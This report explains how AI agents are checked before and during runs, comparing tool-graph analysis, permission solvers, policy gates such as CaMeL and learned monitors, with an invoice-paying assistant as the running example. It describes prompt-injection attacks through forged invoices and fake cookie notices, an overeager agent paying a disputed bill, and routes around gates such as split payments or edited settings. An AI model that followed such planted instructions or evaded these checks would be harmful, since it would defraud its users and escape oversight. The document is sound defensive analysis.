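# When to Check AI Agents with Static Analysis and When with Model-Based Monitors

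## How an agent's actions are checked and how a check can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until a task is done. The tools are functions that can, for example, read a file, search a database or send an email. The model picks each step based on what it has read so far, so its builders cannot list in advance everything it will do, and they add safety checks. Some checks apply fixed rules to the agent's permissions and the possible orders of its tool calls. Others use a second trained model to judge whether an action looks safe. Which kind to use depends a good deal on the errors each kind makes.

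### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small company uses an AI office assistant that can read email and files, look up suppliers in the company's register, send email, pay invoices and ask a person for approval. An employee types "deal with this week's invoices" and goes to lunch.

An agent's model acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a request to pay a supplier's invoice for 840 dollars. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an interpreter, a regular program with no model in it, reads this text, makes the actual call and runs the model again with the result added to its input. This is useful for safety because ordinary code controls the step between the request and the payment and can block the payment.

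A permission is a rule about which tools, data or destinations the agent may use, and under what conditions. The company in this example wants a person to approve any payment above 1,000 dollars before it goes out, and it wants no confidential file to leave the company by email. The first rule is easy to write down exactly, but the second is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as confidential.

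A tool graph is a map of the steps and tools an agent can use and the orders in which one can follow another. Many software kits for building agents already contain one. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four such kits and labels each step as a tool, a model call, a branching point or a human approval. One can check whether the assistant could ever pay without approval by deleting the approval step from the graph and looking for any remaining route from the start to the payment tool. If there is one, the design permits an unapproved payment, even if no one has ever seen the agent make one. Some agents may call any tool at any time, so their graphs connect every step to every other and rule out very little.

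Why would the assistant do something harmful at all? Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes, and all of them fit the invoice case:

- The assistant may be overeager, and pay a disputed bill because the employee wanted the pile cleared.
- It may make an honest mistake and pick the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names.
- It may fall for a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider planted in an email to redirect it.
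- It may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote that it did not then see in practice.

### Three places for a check

The earliest checks happen before deployment. Static analysis examines code, configuration or a tool graph without running it, to learn what could happen in any run. The route search above is one example. Adam and colleagues instead analyse the code of the tools. In their demonstration, a file-writing tool also sends usage statistics over the network. The tool's description leaves this out, but the analysis finds the network call in the code.

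A check can also run before each tool call, while the agent works. If ordinary code decides by fixed rules, for example by comparing 840 with 1,000, the check is a policy gate. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python conditions on a call's arguments and on the state of a database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tests every proposed call against it. If a trained model decides, the check is a learned monitor. An LLM judge is a learned monitor made by prompting a general language model with criteria and a record of the agent's actions. It can consider whether "deal with this week's invoices" covered a bill that the employee had complained about on Tuesday.

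Finally, a filter can check what the agent reads, scanning incoming emails, files and web pages for planted instructions before the text reaches the model. Anthropic runs such a probe in its coding agent, Claude Code. When the probe flags a passage, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning next to it. Most of these filters are learned, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in any number of ways.

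*NOMOS* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of check, guardrails that govern text and gates that govern tool calls. For example, a classifier that screens messages for toxic language will pass a polite email that contains the company's payroll data.

Telling an agent in its prompt to behave is not a check. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because the instruction guides the model but does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

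Checks at run time and checks before deployment can each miss errors. A gate or monitor checks only the calls the agent makes. Xavier and colleagues describe an email agent whose developer forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step for normal-priority mail, so those messages silently stop. A run-time check catches nothing until such a message comes in, while an analysis of the graph finds the dead end immediately. But an analysis before deployment can't examine amounts, recipients or user instructions, because they don't exist yet, whereas a gate can examine all of a call's arguments.

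### Static, deterministic and sound

People who praise rule-based checks often confuse three qualities, though a check can have any one of them without the other two. A check is static if it works without running the agent. It is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict for the same input. It is sound if it misses no violation of the stated property within the system as modelled.

Suppose the company blocks every outgoing email that contains the word "confidential". Ordinary code makes the comparison, so the same email always gets the same verdict. But the check lets through a salary list that doesn't contain the word, and a file in which someone has typed the word with a space in the middle. This blocklist is deterministic, but it is neither static nor sound. *ToolGuardian* (2026), whose own policy engine is rule-based, notes that a deterministic check isn't necessarily correct,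 and that a policy isn't necessarily complete just because a machine can execute its rules. Anthropic uses a list to pick out user permissions too broad to leave switched on, and acknowledges that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

The graph analysis of Xavier and colleagues has the same kind of weakness. For one of the four kits, their software identifies a human approval step by looking for "human" in the step's name. A step called "manager sign-off" therefore counts as a model call, and the analysis raises a false alarm about a missing approval. More seriously, an automatic step called "human resources lookup" could count as human approval, and the analysis would then approve a route that has none. The proofs behind the route search remain valid, but they apply to a graph in which a step is mislabelled.

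A check can be static without being deterministic. A developer can paste the tool graph into a chatbot and ask whether any route reaches payment without approval. This review is static because the agent doesn't run, but the chatbot may answer differently on a second try and may miss a route both times. Many conventional static analysers are also unsound, meaning they can miss real problems. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) note in their university textbook *Static Program Analysis* that modern tools for real programming languages often give up soundness to gain precision and speed.

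A check can also be sound without being static. For example, a gate that refuses every payment above 1,000 dollars without a recorded approval works only at run time. If every payment has to pass through the gate and its code is correct, it misses no violation of that rule. It would still allow four payments of 750 dollars that together settle a 3,000-dollar invoice, because the rule covers only single payments. The gate is still sound, but the rule doesn't express what the company meant, and more careful enforcement can't fix that.

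Soundness is also easy to achieve on its own, because a gate that refuses every call is sound, even though it is useless.

"Sound" has two meanings when it describes a checking tool. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that a verification tool is usually called sound if it misses no errors, and an automated testing tool if all the errors it reports are real. The secure-coding standard from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University calls an analyser "sound" if it raises no false alarms and "complete" if it misses no errors. A vendor who advertises a sound analyser may therefore mean either. In this report, a sound tool is always one that misses no errors.

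### The two errors

A false positive is a safe action or design that a check blocks or flags. A false negative is an unsafe one that it lets through. Suppose the office assistant makes 10,000 tool calls in a month, of which 20 are unsafe, and that a check gives these (invented) results:

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Safe calls | 100 (false positives) | 9,880 | 9,980 |
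| Total | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe calls that the check allows, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe calls that it blocks, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%.

Those two rates use different totals, so a false-positive rate of only 1% can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Here 100 of the 116 blocks are, and an employee who looks into a blocked call will find nothing wrong about six times in seven. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This check gives the right verdict on 98.96% of calls, but one that allows everything would be right on 99.8%, because unsafe calls are so rare.

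Real agents also take mostly harmless actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily unsafe, and the model may have mislabelled some calls, but the figure suggests that serious cases are rare.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Stricter criteria would catch some of the four missed calls but also block more of the safe ones. A sound analysis is at one extreme of this tradeoff because it allows no false negatives for its stated property, within its model, however many false positives result.

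### Why sound analyses raise false alarms

An analysis that runs before deployment has no invoice data, so it must allow for a future payment of any amount, including 5,000 dollars. The rule forbids unapproved payments above 1,000 dollars. The analysis therefore has to raise an alarm if the graph has a route to payment without approval.

Suppose the company's bank rejects any transfer above 500 dollars from this account. Then no run of the assistant can break the rule, so the alarm is false. The analysis raised it because its model of the system did not include the bank's limit. This is over-approximation, which means treating more behaviours as possible than actually are, so that none is missed.

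Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains the logic with sets. Let R be everything the system can really do, F the forbidden behaviours, and A the behaviours that the analysis treats as possible. In a sound analysis, A contains all of R, so if A and F do not overlap, R and F cannot overlap either, and the system is safe. If A and F do overlap, the analysis raises an alarm, which is false if the overlap lies entirely outside R. No analysis can make A exactly equal to R for every system. Testing tries only a subset of R, so a clean result does not rule out forbidden behaviour in the untried runs.

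The bank's limit makes the warning about large payments a false alarm, but a lack of past incidents would not be enough. Even if the suppliers have never billed more than 300 dollars, an outsider can send a forged invoice for 5,000, and that run belongs to R whether or not anyone has seen it.

A shrinks when the analysis has better information. Suppose the developer adds a line of ordinary code that sends every amount above 1,000 dollars to a person for review. On the branch that goes straight to payment, the analysis can then replace "some number" with "at most 1,000", and it no longer raises the alarm.

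The same thing happens with data other than numbers. Adam and colleagues consider a tool that writes to whatever file path the model supplies. The path is unknown until the tool runs, so a purely static check has to consider every path on the machine, and it rejects the tool even when the actual write would have gone to the permitted folder. In the graphs that Xavier and colleagues analyze, the unknown is which branch the model will choose. Their analysis follows every branch, including ones the agent would never take, and they describe it as sound but potentially conservative. They did not measure how many false alarms it produces.

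### Fewer people in the loop

Until recently, a person usually checked an agent's actions by clicking "approve", but people now do less of this checking. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in a week of internal data, Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked for approval on 15.8% of its tool calls, and people approved 97.1% of those requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate.

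Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for human approval. Still, the size of the drop within a session suggests that testers became fatigued.

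Meanwhile, agents' tasks are getting longer. In February 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That is human working time, not how long the agent runs, but Anthropic already promotes leaving its models to run for hours on large tasks. A later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress in public models. Nobody will read every request an agent makes over a run of several hours, so most of the checking has to be automatic. When should an automatic check be a static analysis or a fixed rule, and when should it be a trained model?

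One approach is to use rules wherever a rule can be written. *From Alignment to Access Control* takes this approach, and its supporters accept false alarms in order to cover runs that nobody has tried. Another view is that a model has to judge each action in context, since many harmful actions are harmful only because the user did not want them. For example, an assistant whose job is to pay bills might pay one that the user disputes, and that tool call can look exactly like a correct one. On this view, the model's builders should measure and reduce its errors.

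The third answer is to combine the two. Kiro now applies the user's own rules first, then uses a language model for whatever those rules leave open. Somebody still has to decide which harms to check with rules and which with the model, and whether the model may overrule a rule. They also have to estimate how many false alarms people will put up with before they switch the checks off.

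## The case for analysing tool graphs and permissions before the agent runs

People who want to check agents before deployment argue that tests and run-time checks cover only the runs that happen, so a dangerous route in the design can go unnoticed until the agent takes it. If the invoice assistant's design has ten yes-or-no branches in a row, there are 1,024 routes through it, and a developer who tries fifty has covered about 5%. A search of the graph covers all 1,024 without trying each one, because it visits each step once and notes which steps can follow.

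The result of the graph search doesn't depend on which branch the model picks, so it still holds if the company switches models or a planted instruction takes over the current one. Fixing the design before the agent runs is also much easier than recovering a payment afterwards.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes the same argument about permissions. Its *Introducing Cedar Analysis* points out that most teams test particular cases, such as whether Alice can view one document, and that such tests catch only the obvious mistakes.

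### Searching for a way around approval

Agentproof, the tool that Xavier and colleagues built to extract tool graphs, also records which tools each tool step can call and labels the arrows between steps, for example as direct, conditional or part of a loop. It then runs six structural checks:

- Can the agent get from the start to every exit?
- Can it get to some exit from every step it can reach?
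- Does every step other than an exit lead somewhere?
- Does every arrow out of a branching point carry the label "conditional"?
- Does every tool step name its tools?
- Is there a human approval step anywhere in the graph?

The last of these is weak, because an approval step for holiday requests would satisfy it. An optional version, the human-gate coverage check, is much closer to what a company wants. It takes a list of sensitive tools and tests whether every route to them passes through an approval step.

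Suppose the invoice assistant has this graph:

```
start             -> read next invoice
read next invoice -> look up supplier
look up supplier  -> check amount
check amount      -> pay invoice         (500 dollars or less)
check amount      -> ask for approval    (more than 500 dollars)
ask for approval  -> pay invoice
pay invoice       -> email supplier
email supplier    -> read next invoice, or finish
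```

The coverage check is the route search from the first section. With "ask for approval" deleted, it still reaches "read next invoice", "look up supplier", "check amount" and "pay invoice". Since "pay invoice" is on the sensitive list, the check raises an alarm and prints the route it found. The method is correct because a route that avoids every approval step survives the deletion, and a route that uses one does not. If the search had failed to reach "pay invoice", every route to payment would have had to go through a person. (It would not follow that the person said yes. A design that pays after a refusal passes this check too.)

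The alarm is false. The company requires approval only for payments above 1,000 dollars, and the developer set the limit at 500 to be safe, so the route that skips approval carries only payments that the company allows without it. This is another case of over-approximation, because Agentproof's search ignores the conditions on the arrows.

A better search would also track whether the amount is "small" (500 dollars or less) or "large" (anything more), moving through pairs of a step and a range. The amount isn't known in advance, so the search begins with both (start, small) and (start, large), and both reach "check amount". From there the small invoice can go to "pay invoice", but the large one can go only to "ask for approval", which the check has deleted. The search therefore never reaches (pay invoice, large). No small payment is above 1,000 dollars, so the alarm disappears, but the search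 may have to cover up to 16 pairs instead of 8 steps.

With the two ranges, the check can still catch a developer's mistake. If the developer had typed 5,000 instead of 500, "small" would include a payment of 3,000 dollars, and the alarm would correctly remain. But the refinement is valid only if the assistant pays the same amount that the code checks. If the model writes the amount afresh when it calls the payment tool, the code could check 400 and the assistant could then pay 4,000. The analysis would have to go back to "any amount" at the payment step, and the alarm would return. Xavier and colleagues leave the use of branch conditions to future work.

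### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what has already happened in a run. Say the company wants the assistant to email the supplier after each payment, before it makes the next one. The graph alone has no record of whether an email is outstanding, so Agentproof translates the rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads one event at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. This one has three:

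- *Idle*: no email is outstanding. A payment moves the machine to *waiting*.
- *Waiting*: the assistant has paid and not yet emailed. An email moves the machine back to *idle*, and another payment moves it to *violated*.
- *Violated*: the assistant has broken the rule, and the machine stays here.

The search then runs over pairs of a graph step and an automaton state. In the graph above, an email follows every payment, so the automaton never reaches *violated*. Suppose the developer adds a shortcut from "pay invoice" straight back to "read next invoice", for suppliers who don't want emails. The search follows the shortcut with the automaton in *waiting*, passes through the supplier lookup and the amount check, and reaches "pay invoice" again, which moves the automaton to *violated*. The chain of pairs shows the developer the route that led to the violation.

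The assistant could go around this loop forever, but the search ends because it skips any pair of step and state it has already explored, since repeating one would reveal nothing new. The search therefore explores at most the number of steps times the number of states, here 8 × 3 = 24 pairs. A rule that forbids a tool altogether needs two states, and a rule that one event must follow another within k steps needs k + 2. Joining two rules with "and" multiplies their state counts, so a long list of rules takes less computation to check one at a time.

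The rule language has seven forms, and it is easy to write a rule that is weaker than intended. "An email follows each payment" is violated only if a second payment comes before the email. If a run makes one payment and stops without sending an email, the machine stays in *waiting* and Agentproof reports nothing. The company would need the form with a step limit to catch that mistake. One of Xavier and colleagues' sample rules is meant to ensure that somebody approves a software deployment, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment, and a single deployment that nobody ever approves doesn't violate it. The language also can't refer to earlier steps, so it has no direct form for "no payment without an earlier approval", which the coverage check has to handle instead.

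### What Agentproof found

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical mistakes. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no route reaches, one had a mislabelled branching point, and one had a tool step that names no tool. Ten had no human approval step, according to the weak version of the check. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that these figures can't be used to estimate how common such defects are in real agents.

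They also report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. It was perfect for the purely structural checks and 0.75 for the human-presence check, with one false positive. One false positive at that precision means three correct alarms, so the other six of the ten must be ones they classed as "arguable" and left out of the calculation. Counting those as false would lower the precision to 0.3. The search made no mistake in any of these cases. The disagreement is over whether a low-risk workflow needs a person at all, which the company has to decide before it switches the check on.

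The best evidence for the main argument is a small comparison with testing. It used 15 ordering rules and ten random runs of each workflow, 180 in all. The graph search found the violations of the "never" and "followed by" rules that showed up in those runs, plus one that did not, a missing human review after the agent drafts an email. One extra violation isn't many, but these graphs are tiny, and ten random runs should visit most of the branches in a twelve-step graph. I expect the gap to grow with larger designs.

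The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps, which is fast enough for a company to run them at every code change. Doing so would also help if someone secretly added a branch that bypasses the approval step to a shared workflow library, though Xavier and colleagues know of no such attack so far.

For a developer deciding whether to keep the tool, the most important missing number is probably the share of alarms that come from branches no real run could take. The Agentproof paper also points out that the algorithms are standard and that a short script could find a dead end. The tool saves the work of building the graph. For an eight-step email workflow, a general-purpose checker needs a hand-written model of about 60 lines, while Agentproof needs one function call, provided it recovers the graph correctly.

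Static analysis can also check the data that passes between steps. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) specifies what must be true before each step starts and what the step should make true. In the invoice case, the payment step might need a supplier number that matches the register. If no earlier step produces one, the workflow fails the check before anyone runs it. The proof rests on the large assumption that a model will produce a step's specified result if it is given what the step requires, and a language model also writes the conditions.

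Even so, workflows that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than workflows that failed, in tests with five leading models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. This suggests that defects visible before a run affect what happens during it. However, the result only measures task performance, and a workflow that does its task very well can still leak a file.

### Asking a solver about permissions

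When the tool graph rules out very little, the company can still analyse what each call is allowed to do. Amazon has for years analysed its cloud customers' access policies, which specify who may read a file or send a message, and the same method works when an agent makes the request.

Its tool Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described in 2018, translates a policy into a logical formula. A request has a requester, an action and a resource, and sometimes further details such as the network it comes from. The policy consists of statements that allow requests and statements that deny them. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the conditions of the allow statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on those of the deny statements, then the policy grants a request exactly when

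(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

is true. Zelkova passes formulas like this to an SMT solver, a program that takes a formula about numbers, strings and the like and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

In one example, a policy lets everyone read everything in a university course folder, except that students may not read the exam answers. Because "everyone" includes people outside the university and the exception covers only students, any stranger on the internet can read the answers.

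To catch this, an administrator writes a second policy B that sets the limit on what should be possible, for example that reads may come only from the university's network. The solver then looks for a request that satisfies "Y and not B". Here it would find a read from outside the network. If it proved instead that no such request exists, the administrator would know that Y stays within the limit for every request, including those nobody thought to test.

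Reading policies by eye or scanning them for suspicious patterns doesn't give this assurance. Backes and colleagues show two message-queue policies that differ only in a prefix on one condition. Both seem to accept messages from a single source, but with the prefix the condition means "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source therefore gets through, and anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova marks the policy with the prefix as open to the world and the other as closed.

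The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly, but the policies people actually write are much easier. On a million randomly selected questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and several of Amazon's services called it automatically, for instance to label storage as public or not public. A more recent article, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, reports about a billion calls a day to one solver, cvc5, though that total includes uses other than access policies. No other static method in this section has a comparable production record.

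Zelkova returns "unknown" when its solver runs out of time. A user who wants to catch every violation has to treat "unknown" as a possible violation, so even an exact method can produce false alarms when it doesn't finish.

### Why a restricted language gives exact answers

Unlike the graph search, a solver that finishes does not have to over-approximate. The difference comes from the policy languages. An ordinary program can contain a loop that behaves differently on its millionth pass, and no analyser can settle every question about every such program. Zelkova's policy language has no loops, can compare numbers but not add them, and cannot take the length of a string. Each policy therefore corresponds to one finite formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy grants.

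Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) aimed to make the translation complete as well as sound, so that the analysis also raises no false alarms, and to ensure that the solver can always reach an answer in principle. In terms of Cousot's sets, the analysis then treats as possible exactly those behaviours that are possible.

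Leaving out general loops was not enough to prevent false alarms, as one of their examples shows. Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, but membership can't be circular, so a condition that holds only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A can never be true. A solver that lacks this rule will construct a case in which each team contains the other, and report a violation that can't happen.

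Cutler and colleagues remove the false alarm by adding the law "no team belongs to itself, directly or through others" only for the teams, users and resources that a policy refers to. Any one policy refers to a finite number of these, so the solver can still finish. If the law is stated for all teams, the solver can't always decide the problem, and in practice it times out. On their three example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

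Because the analysis raises no false alarms, it is useful for everyday editing. In an AWS example, the developer of a photo-sharing application splits one long policy into three short ones. The original policy let owners see their own photos and let everyone see public images. The new version appears equivalent, but it has a separate statement that blocks private files. The analysis shows that it is less permissive, because the block also applies to owners, who can no longer see their own private photos. A tester would have found this error only by trying to view a private photo as its owner. After the developer corrects it, the tool proves that the two versions grant exactly the same requests.

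A mistake in the translation would undermine every answer the analyser gives, and it could go unnoticed. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) therefore wrote the translation in the proof language Lean and proved it correct, along with five analyses that an AWS service uses. The proofs exposed subtle bugs during development. Each question took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, and a demonstration tool found likely mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications. The proof does not cover the solver, so a bug there could still produce a wrong answer.

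AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against Cedar policies before allowing it. Customers can describe a rule in plain English, and the service translates it into Cedar. Before the rule takes effect, AWS uses automated reasoning to find policies that are too permissive, too strict, or contain conditions that can never be met.

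This catches many slips, but it can't show that the policy matches what the customer meant. If the sentence about payments above 1,000 dollars were translated into a rule about payments above 10,000, the policy would still be consistent. Comparing it with an outer limit would expose the error, if someone had written that limit correctly.

The restrictions also limit what a Cedar policy can check. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, using the request and stored data about users and resources. It can't add up earlier payments by itself, so the four payments of 750 dollars from the first section would still go through unless the application supplied a running total.

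### Loops without a limit

An agent can also do damage by never stopping. If the supplier register is down, for example, the assistant might look up the same supplier all night, paying for a model call each time. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, a cycle that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit on how often.

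Agentproof's exit checks don't find most such loops because the loops usually have an exit. In an open-source project called bisheng, Hou and colleagues found code that keeps calling a model as long as the latest reply contains a tool call. When the tool call is a web search, the code adds it to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends only when a reply contains no tool call, because the code has no cap on the number of rounds and no time limit. Its "break" command exits only a smaller loop inside the main one.

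Agents work by looping, so the tool IAL-Scan looks only for cycles that can repeat something costly or keep adding to the agent's memory. It then tests whether a fixed limit covers the *whole* cycle. A cap of three tries on the supplier lookup won't stop the larger loop if the assistant responds to the third failure by restarting the invoice. Most agent kits offer such limits, but developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place.

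Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 repositories of agent code. It reported 74 loops, and their manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. Six false alarms across that many repositories is a manageable number. But precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed, and the tool is more like an ordinary bug-finder than a proof. It traces names through the code only lightly, and it leaves out cases where the agent keeps working without making progress but the code doesn't show it. So 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the total, is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how common the problem is.

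### Working out the largest bill in advance

If every loop has a limit, one can calculate the worst case before the agent starts. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for agents built from steps that each have a maximum number of attempts and a separate check on the result. Suppose the invoice assistant gets three attempts to read an invoice, two to match the supplier and three to prepare the payment. It can make at most 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 attempts.

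The maximum number of attempts is harder to calculate when a late failure can send work back. If the supplier turns out to be wrong at the payment step, the assistant has to redo an earlier step, and the attempt count for that step resets. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that with at most R such repairs in a run, the worst case is the original total times (R + 1). Two repairs therefore raise the limit from 8 attempts to 24. The company can calculate this limit from the configuration before it authorises the run.

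The proof requires all the steps to share one repair budget. If each step had its own, two steps could send work back to each other forever without either budget running out. With a shared budget, each repair uses up part of it and nothing restores it, so the process has to end. As with Cedar, no procedure can decide every case of the general problem, where a system can restore budgets it has already used. Bhardwaj and colleagues get an answer by allowing only designs that meet conditions they can reason about.

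Limiting the number of attempts doesn't cap spending if a single attempt can run for hours. The system therefore enforces the spending ceiling during attempts as well as between them, and keeps a reserve so that an agent it stops can still write a handover.

This analysis assumes that the running code enforces the limits in the configuration. When Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own work, they found six limits that they had declared in a readable place but that no code enforced. One was an assumption in one of their proofs.

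## The case for fixed rules at every tool call

Static analysis can prove that the invoice assistant never reaches the payment tool without passing the amount check, but it can't predict which account number the model will put in the payment call, perhaps after reading an email from a stranger.

A policy gate can check that number. Because the gate is ordinary code outside the model, its rules hold for every payment that passes through it, even if the model makes a mistake or is under an attacker's control. But the gate runs only when the model makes a tool call, so it can block actions but can't initiate them. For example, it can't make the assistant email a supplier after a payment.

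Most people who favour gates worry about prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers could fix SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing inside it separates the two. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to put more effort into deterministic limits on what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from it.

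In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a detector that stops 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will search for the other 1%. OpenAI tells companies that authorisation has to stay effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends giving agents only the access they need.

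### What a gate needs

Computer security has long had a name for such a gate, the reference monitor, and three requirements for it.

*Every call must go through the gate.* If the assistant also has a web browser and the bank's password, it can bypass the payment gate by paying on the bank's website.

*The agent can't alter the rule.* A gate that reads its 1,000-dollar limit from a settings file can't enforce that limit if the agent can edit the file.

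A fixed rule, such as a line of code that compares an amount with 1,000, is small enough for a person to verify. Nobody can verify the billions of numbers inside a language model in the same way, so supporters of fixed rules want no model in the check at each tool call.

A gate can meet all three requirements and still enforce a rule that is too weak. Suppose a forged email leads the assistant to pay an 840-dollar invoice into an attacker's account. The tool is the right one and the amount is under the limit. The gate can refuse this payment only if it checks where the account number came from.

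### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and others, describes CaMeL, a system that tracks this. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools.

CaMeL works as follows:

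1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is regular code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the program needs a fact from some text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their records.
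4. Before each tool call, a small Python function for that tool examines the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

Say an employee types "pay this week's invoice from Hartley Paper", and the privileged model writes this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Hartley Paper", topic="invoice")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay_invoice(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
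```

The latest matching email is a forgery. It gives the attacker's account number, and it also tells the assistant to forward the payroll file.

The payroll instruction has no effect because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the email, and no line of the program sends a file. Even if the email completely fools the quarantined model, that model has no tool for sending files.

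The quarantined model does, however, return the attacker's account number, and the program passes it to the payment tool as planned. If the company relied only on separating the two models, it would lose 840 dollars. The DeepMind team pointed out this flaw in Willison's proposal, using an example in which an attacker changes the address a document is sent to.

But CaMeL's interpreter has recorded that the account number came from an outside email. If the company's policy allows only account numbers from the employee or the supplier register, the interpreter blocks the payment or prompts the employee about it.

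This policy would block an honest Hartley invoice too. The program can avoid that by looking up the account in the register, where the attacker can't change it. But the amount still has to come from the email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule that refuses any payment whose recipient *or amount* comes from an untrusted source, which would stop every invoice that arrives by email. The company could instead accept outside amounts up to 1,000 dollars, but then a forger can change an invoice for 840 dollars to 990.

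The list of permitted readers protects confidential files. For example, if only the personnel department may read a salary file, the email tool blocks sending the file, or a summary of it, to anyone else. This works even if the file doesn't contain the word "confidential", which the blocklist in the first section relied on.

Reader lists are one reason an analysis has to leave some checks until run time. Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool that checks CaMeL's programs before they run. The tool has the exact plan for one task rather than a graph of everything the agent might do, yet it could reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts such as who has access to a shared file when the program runs.

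The DeepMind team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. CaMeL solved 77% of them, and an undefended system solved 84%. Other groups have measured lower scores. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it solved 49 of the 97 tasks. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, measured 43% for CaMeL and 66% with no defence, though CaMeL competes with their own system. CaMeL's score depends heavily on the model it uses, because that model must write a correct program without seeing the data.

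### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL guarantees that the agent makes only the calls in the program and that each call meets its policy, whatever the emails contain. Several kinds of harm are still possible.

Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if a phishing message persuades an employee to paste in a harmful request, CaMeL will carry it out. CaMeL also doesn't check the text it shows people, so a summary can repeat an attacker's instruction and the employee may follow it. Secrets can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

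An attacker can also influence which of the program's own branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their programs need many branches because the planner can't see the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already has a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. A policy on the tool can't easily prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

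And somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the DeepMind team lists among CaMeL's limitations.

### How labels spread

CaMeL's records are a kind of information-flow label, a technique that dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also uses such labels. In FIDES, the model chooses each step after seeing earlier results, as in an ordinary agent, rather than following a fixed program.

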